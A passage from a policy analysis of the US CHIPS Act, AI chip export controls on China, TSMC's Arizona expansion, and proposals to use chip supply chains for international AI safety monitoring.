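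Critics also object to the race itself. Dylan Patel, chief analyst at the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, described the October 2022 export controls as "a declaration of full-scale technological economic cold war". If each government believes that the other means to cripple it, both have reason to hurry and little reason to share information about dangerous systems. Belfield (2024) supports the controls but concedes part of this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency to monitor advanced AI and lists China's objections to the controls among the things that could keep China from joining.

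When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it had trained cheaply, many commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended the controls in January 2025. He argued that cheaper training makes each chip more valuable, because developers spend the savings on better models, and that China would need millions of chips to match the United States in the years ahead. Amodei also has an interest in the controls, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

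Belfield adds that AI chips go out of date so quickly that a country cannot rely on a stockpile for long. In 2024 he judged smuggling to be fairly small and Chinese self-sufficiency to be years, if not decades, away. The objection is that the controls lead China to become self-sufficient sooner.

The history of China's national chip fund is mixed evidence on whether American export controls pushed China to build its own chip industry. China set up the fund in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls, so it already wanted its own industry. But the fund's third and largest phase, about $47.5 billion, came in 2024, after the controls. Beijing may have been responding to them or carrying on with its plan.

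A large lead might make the AI race safer by giving the leading country time for tests it would skip in a close contest, but only if it uses that time. Supporters of chip export controls are winning the argument in Congress. In early December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed bills to tighten the controls, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes many other Republicans also moving toward tighter controls.

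### Chip supply as a lever for AI safety

Some researchers value the concentration of chipmaking for safety reasons unrelated to American advantage. If only a few companies can make the chips that dangerous AI systems require, governments can find out who has those chips and set conditions on their use. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, compares chips with nuclear material. Each kind of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. These companies are in the United States and four of its partners, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The relevant chips also make up only about one in 400,000 of those the industry produces.

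Belfield's plan starts with a registry. Each advanced AI chip would have a unique identity, and makers and sellers would report every transfer. The registry could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors would then check a random sample of chips. Later chips could help confirm their location by answering a coded message, since a chip moved to another continent would take measurably longer to reply. Eventually, the participating countries would refuse to sell large numbers of chips to any state that did not meet agreed safety standards.

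The plan depends on AI continuing to need huge amounts of compute, and Belfield says that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken it. The plan also depends on timing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware governance mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, such as counting a chip's calculations in hardware, were the least developed. He cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in 2026, they would therefore be in wide use between about 2031 and 2034, and Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated for much longer than that.

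Moving fabs to the United States would change this lever less than one might expect. A registry would need no additional member, because TSMC is the same company whether it makes a chip in Hsinchu or Phoenix. The move would give American officials more direct legal authority. They could inspect an Arizona fab or halt its shipments under domestic law, whereas in Taiwan they rely on the Taiwanese government and on export rules that reach abroad. But even if the United States reached Raimondo's 20 percent, most leading-edge production would still lie outside American officials' direct control. Dutch firms would still build the lithography machines, and Japanese firms would still supply most of the photoresist.

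So the main effect is to shift some of the control from Taiwan to Washington. This would make American rules easier to enforce, but it might make an international agreement harder to reach, because other countries would have less leverage if the United States ignored the standards it imposed on them. That control would weaken if the subsidies created several new leading-edge manufacturers, or if Europe, Japan and India each paid for their own. Kannan and Feldgoise feared such a subsidy race among allies. A competitive Chinese industry would weaken it far more, since China could supply itself and anyone else the agreement shut out. Huang's objection therefore matters for safety as well as trade, because using this control against China gives China a reason to become self-sufficient.

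### Where the two sides disagree on the facts

Several of these arguments turn on questions that evidence could answer:

- How much of the new construction would companies have started without grants or the tax credit, and how much would tariffs have produced without either?
- How much more does a leading-edge fab cost in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea, and does a 35 percent credit exceed the difference?
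- Did the labour, childcare and community conditions delay awards or construction, or did the time go elsewhere?
- Can American plants package AI processors and supply their high-bandwidth memory in quantity, and if not, when will they?
- How far behind are China's chipmakers, and have the export controls widened that gap or narrowed it?
- How many companies and countries will be able to make leading AI chips by the time the tools for monitoring them are ready?

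## What the record shows on the disputed points

### Did the subsidies cause the building?

TSMC's campus in Phoenix is the best test of this question because the company pledged money there before the Act existed and kept raising the total afterwards. TSMC chose the site in 2020 and pledged $12 billion. Its announcement that May mentioned support from the federal government and Arizona, and a month later two senators introduced a bill offering $52 billion for the chip industry. So TSMC already had reason to expect subsidies when it made its first pledge.

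| Date | TSMC's total pledge | What else happened | $6.6 billion grant as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | No federal programme yet | – |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Four months after the signing | – |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | Preliminary grant agreement | 10.2% |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Tariff threats, no new grant | 4.0% |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Trade deal with Taiwan, no new grant | 2.5% |

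In the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*, officials credited the last increase to the trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026. In the same release, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, instead cited strong multiyear demand from American customers.

The White House's larger figure of $365 billion counts $100 billion twice. At a groundbreaking in Phoenix on 4 December 2026, Wei spoke of an additional $100 billion, and President Trump added it to the existing $265 billion. TSMC then explained that Wei had meant July's increase and that its total had not changed, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). A White House official still stood by $365 billion.

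The grant probably did little to bring about the last $200 billion, but it may have mattered more for the first three fabs. According to the Congressional Research Service, TSMC delayed its second fab by at least a year in January 2024 and gave uncertainty about its federal award as one reason. By December 2025 the company was reportedly bringing that fab forward from 2028 to 2027, and an executive credited demand for AI. This suggests that the subsidy affected TSMC's schedule and that customer demand later affected it more. But TSMC was still negotiating its award in January 2024, so it had an incentive to make the project look dependent on the money.

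The tax credit is harder to dismiss than the grant. If the whole $65 billion had qualified at the original 25 percent rate, the credit would have been worth about $16 billion, well over twice the grant. TSMC held its December groundbreaking, for the fifth phase of the campus, 27 days before the deadline for starting construction. The timing may be a coincidence, and the date of a ceremony does not establish when construction began for tax purposes. If Congress lets the credit expire, there will be better evidence of its effect than any that exists now, because it will be possible to see whether TSMC still builds its later fabs on time.

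The Commerce Department did not use need as a separate criterion when it chose which chip factories to subsidize. GAO lists six selection criteria for that competition, including national security, commercial viability and financial strength. It lists a project's need for the subsidy to be viable in the United States as a criterion only for the later competition, which covered materials and equipment. Officials did examine profits, costs and the expected tax credit when they set the size of awards.

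### What the hiring figures show

The most careful attempt to isolate the Act's effect on the industry as a whole concerns jobs. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, a January 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, compares American counties before and after June 2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the law. It uses difference-in-differences, which takes the change in jobs in counties the policy should affect and subtracts the change in similar counties it should not. The result measures the policy's effect only if jobs in both groups would have followed the same trend without the policy.

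Two comparisons use quarterly data from 2015 to early 2025. The first compares counties that already had chip facilities with other high-tech counties. The second compares counties that had a fab with those that had chip facilities but no fab.

| | Chip counties against other high-tech counties | Fab counties against chip counties without a fab |
|---|---|---|
| Counties affected | 149 | 83 |
| Extra chip jobs per county | 110 (12.7%) | 180 (11.8%) |
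| Extra construction jobs per county | 136 | 203 |
| Extra chip jobs nationally | about 16,400 | about 14,900 |

The national figures are the jobs per county multiplied by the number of counties. The three economists also estimate another 15,000 to 30,000 jobs in construction and among suppliers, but this estimate is less certain because several of its components are not statistically significant. They found no clear effect on total employment or output in the counties.

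Nearly all the growth in chip jobs came before the CHIPS Act became law in August 2022. The economists attribute this to companies hiring in anticipation of the law. Chipmakers' shares rose unusually fast the day after Senator Chuck Schumer filed the forerunner bill in May 2021, and Canada's small chip industry had no comparable jump in employment.

Gabriel Chodorow-Reich disputes this in a comment published with the final version in the Brookings Papers on Economic Activity (2025). The comparison counties had fewer than 3,000 chip workers in total, so subtracting their change removes almost nothing, and the estimate mostly reflects the rise in chip employment in the places where the industry was located. Confidentiality rules also hide the county figures for about a quarter of the workforce. The rise coincided with a worldwide chip shortage, and German chip employment followed much the same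 path once he removed jumps caused by reclassifying factories. Another commentator, Pinelopi Goldberg, points out that the national gain had almost disappeared by February 2025, after layoffs at Intel.

Chodorow-Reich also raises a possibility between the two positions, that the shortage may have required new capacity somewhere and the promise of subsidies may have brought it to the United States. TSMC's record fits that account reasonably well, because customers wanted more chips and the subsidies helped decide where the company would make them. The jobs data cannot confirm it, however, and they cover every kind of chip, so they cannot show what happened with AI processors in particular.

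### What held construction up

The Commerce Department finalised its first factory award in September 2024, more than two years after the signing. Companies gave several reasons for their own delays, which the Congressional Research Service has collected:

- **Waiting for federal money.** Samsung moved full production in Taylor, Texas, from 2024 to 2025 before it had even a preliminary agreement, and trade press linked the delay to the wait.
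- **Too few skilled workers.** TSMC put back its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough people to install the equipment.
- **Too few customers.** Intel moved the opening of its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030 and in July 2025 said it might cancel the project.
- **Environmental review.** Micron needed federal approval to fill more than 200 acres of wetland in New York. It has moved its first fab there from 2028 to late 2030, which the county government blamed on shortages of labour and supplies.

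Childcare and community plans, Klein's main examples of excessive conditions, are not on the list. Chodorow-Reich thinks the workforce requirements, including childcare, probably lengthened the wait for awards, but he does not estimate by how much. Erten and colleagues note that the requirement to show that state and local governments would support their projects did hold some applicants back. After most of the delays had already happened, the Trump administration renegotiated workforce terms with nine companies, and some of the amendments removed childcare requirements.

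### AI processors from Arizona

Arizona now makes the central component of a leading AI processor, which it did not do in 2022. By October 2025, TSMC was increasing production of wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell generation in Phoenix (Marquez, *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers*, 2025). The first Arizona-made processors for the GB300, a later Blackwell product, followed in July 2026 (Saleem, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, 2026).

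*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab runs TSMC's 4-nanometre process and was also contributing to the company's profits by July 2026. That weakens the fear that American fabs would survive only on subsidies, although a profit during an AI boom does not show that making chips is as cheap in Arizona as in Taiwan.

AI companies share the fab with other customers. Apple was the first, and Tim Cook said at the December groundbreaking that the campus would make more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026). Phone chips are much smaller than AI processors, so that count does not show how much of the fab's output goes to AI.

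Arizona is also a step behind Taiwan in process technology. Nvidia designed Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, for TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which the first fab does not run. The second fab is meant to run that process, and Chen reported that TSMC would start moving equipment into the building in the last quarter of 2026. Equipment for the third fab is due in September 2027.

Nvidia processors made in Arizona are still flown to Taiwan for advanced packaging. The main American remedy is a plant that Amkor, a packaging company, is building in Peoria, Arizona, with a federal grant of up to $407 million. Amkor has moved the site, and production should now begin in 2028 instead of 2027. In June 2026 Amkor signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC to expand packaging and testing in the United States (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026). A month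 later Nvidia agreed to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance for more capacity in Arizona (Stanciuc, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, 2026), almost four times the federal grant. Packaging has lagged behind the fabs, as Kannan and Feldgoise predicted in 2022, but a private buyer is now paying to close much of the gap.

Memory will probably take longer. Nvidia gets its high-bandwidth memory mainly from SK Hynix, which makes it in South Korea. The Act offers SK Hynix up to $958 million in grants and loans for a plant in Indiana. When the company announced the project in 2024, it planned to begin mass production there in the second half of 2028. The plant is for stacking and packaging memory chips, which could still come from Korea. Micron, whose grant now stands at $6.4 billion, is building memory fabs in Idaho and New York, but the first New York fab will not open until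 2030.

Based on these dates, 2028 is the earliest year companies could make an Nvidia processor, stack its memory and package the two together entirely in the United States. Until then, losing Taiwan would stop the supply of finished processors from Arizona almost as surely as the supply from Taiwan itself.

Progress towards Raimondo's target of 20 percent of leading-edge logic looks better. The forecast that ITIF cites puts the US share of advanced logic capacity at 28 percent by 2032. In April 2025 Wei told investors that about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips would eventually be in Arizona. Both figures predate the July 2026 expansion, but neither guarantees that the United States will reach 20 percent by 2030.

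### Where the factory money went

GAO found that by July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects. That was 89 percent of the money available after Congress set aside $3.5 billion of the original $39 billion for secure military chips. Most of the Biden-era money went to the kinds of chips AI needs. According to the Congressional Research Service, 59 percent of the awards made by January 2025 went to leading-edge logic and about 20 percent to leading-edge memory.

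None of the nine projects added since July 2025 will make AI processors or the memory they need, though they may strengthen industrial supply chains. Five belong to USA Rare Earth, which mines and processes minerals and makes magnets. The others are a metal refinery, a magnet plant and two projects for power semiconductors, which control electric current.

By April 2026 the department had paid out $13.1 billion, about 42 percent of what it had awarded, and $7.865 billion of that went to Intel. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion of the some $23 billion awarded to them, or 22 percent. Their payments are slow mostly by design, because they are paid as they build. Eleven companies had completed 24 milestones, all by the contractual due dates. Of the 125 milestones still in progress, nine had passed their anticipated dates, but none had reached its contractual due date.

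Intel no longer works under those rules. In August 2025 the government took 9.9 percent of the company's shares in exchange for Intel's awards and removed the milestones Intel had not yet met. The amended contract treats Intel's six projects as complete once the company has spent $7.865 billion, the full amount of the award, on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so the department immediately declared all six complete. Intel also does not have to report progress on the old milestones.

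The deal has been a very good investment but is weaker as industrial policy. The government's Intel shares were worth $8.9 billion at the time and about $44.6 billion on 15 July 2026, more than Congress appropriated for the entire factory programme. The original contract let the government withhold payment if Intel failed to build, but Intel could now delay the Ohio fab again without losing any of its award. The government's one new protection is the right to buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business. That discourages Intel from selling its fabs but does not oblige it to finish new ones.

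### What became of the research

The research programme fared far worse than the factories. The Commerce Department cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion Congress appropriated, according to GAO.

Most of that was a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a non-profit that Biden's officials chose to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center. Natcast had signed up 200 companies and universities and was setting up three facilities, one each for extreme ultraviolet lithography (the technique used to print the finest circuits), prototypes and chip design. In August 2025 the department told Natcast that its creation had violated federal law and that the agreement was therefore void. Natcast dismissed its staff and closed the next month. The department recovered most of the money but lost $64.1 million in closing costs, and GAO estimates that the change of course wasted at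 least two years of planning.

The packaging programme fared badly too. In January 2025 the department awarded $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University. One recipient stopped work in February 2026, after the department had failed to pay for milestones completed since May 2025. The department ended another recipient's award in April 2026, and by July officials still had not decided what to do with the remaining two.

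In place of these programmes, the Department of Commerce is buying stakes in companies. GAO counted three new awards worth $900 million: $500 million to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to look for new chipmaking materials; $250 million to I-Pulse for chips that survive harsh conditions; and $150 million to xLight for a new lithography light source. About $2 billion more in preliminary awards is for quantum computing. The department also requires a minority stake in each of the seven companies in its proposed $874 million round for AI hardware.

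Some of these investments suit AI better than a general research centre would, and taxpayers will share any profits. But investing in one company does not give start-ups the shared equipment that Natcast was meant to provide and that Biden's 2023 AI order had asked for. GAO found that the department had no adequate plan for meeting the law's requirements for the centre or the packaging programme, and the department agreed to produce one. The department had spent about 5 percent of the original $11 billion, mostly on research inside NIST.

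Congress has kept science funding far below what the Act authorised. The National Science Foundation received about $9.1 billion of the $15.6 billion authorised for fiscal 2024, and just under half of the $17.8 billion authorised for fiscal 2026 (about $8.75 billion). Ambrose's 2022 warning about the gap between authorised and appropriated money has proved correct, and the gap has grown.

### Has the compute lead over China held?

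The Act's factories have had little time to affect this, so the answer still depends mostly on export controls, which the Trump administration has loosened. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The next month the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. China's own output was still small then. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. His estimate suggests that, three years into the controls, Chinese firms had not come close to replacing Nvidia in volume, but it is now eighteen months old and doesn't show whether China has since narrowed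 the gap. If Congress passes the bills to tighten the controls, policy will move back towards the one Sullivan set out in 2022.
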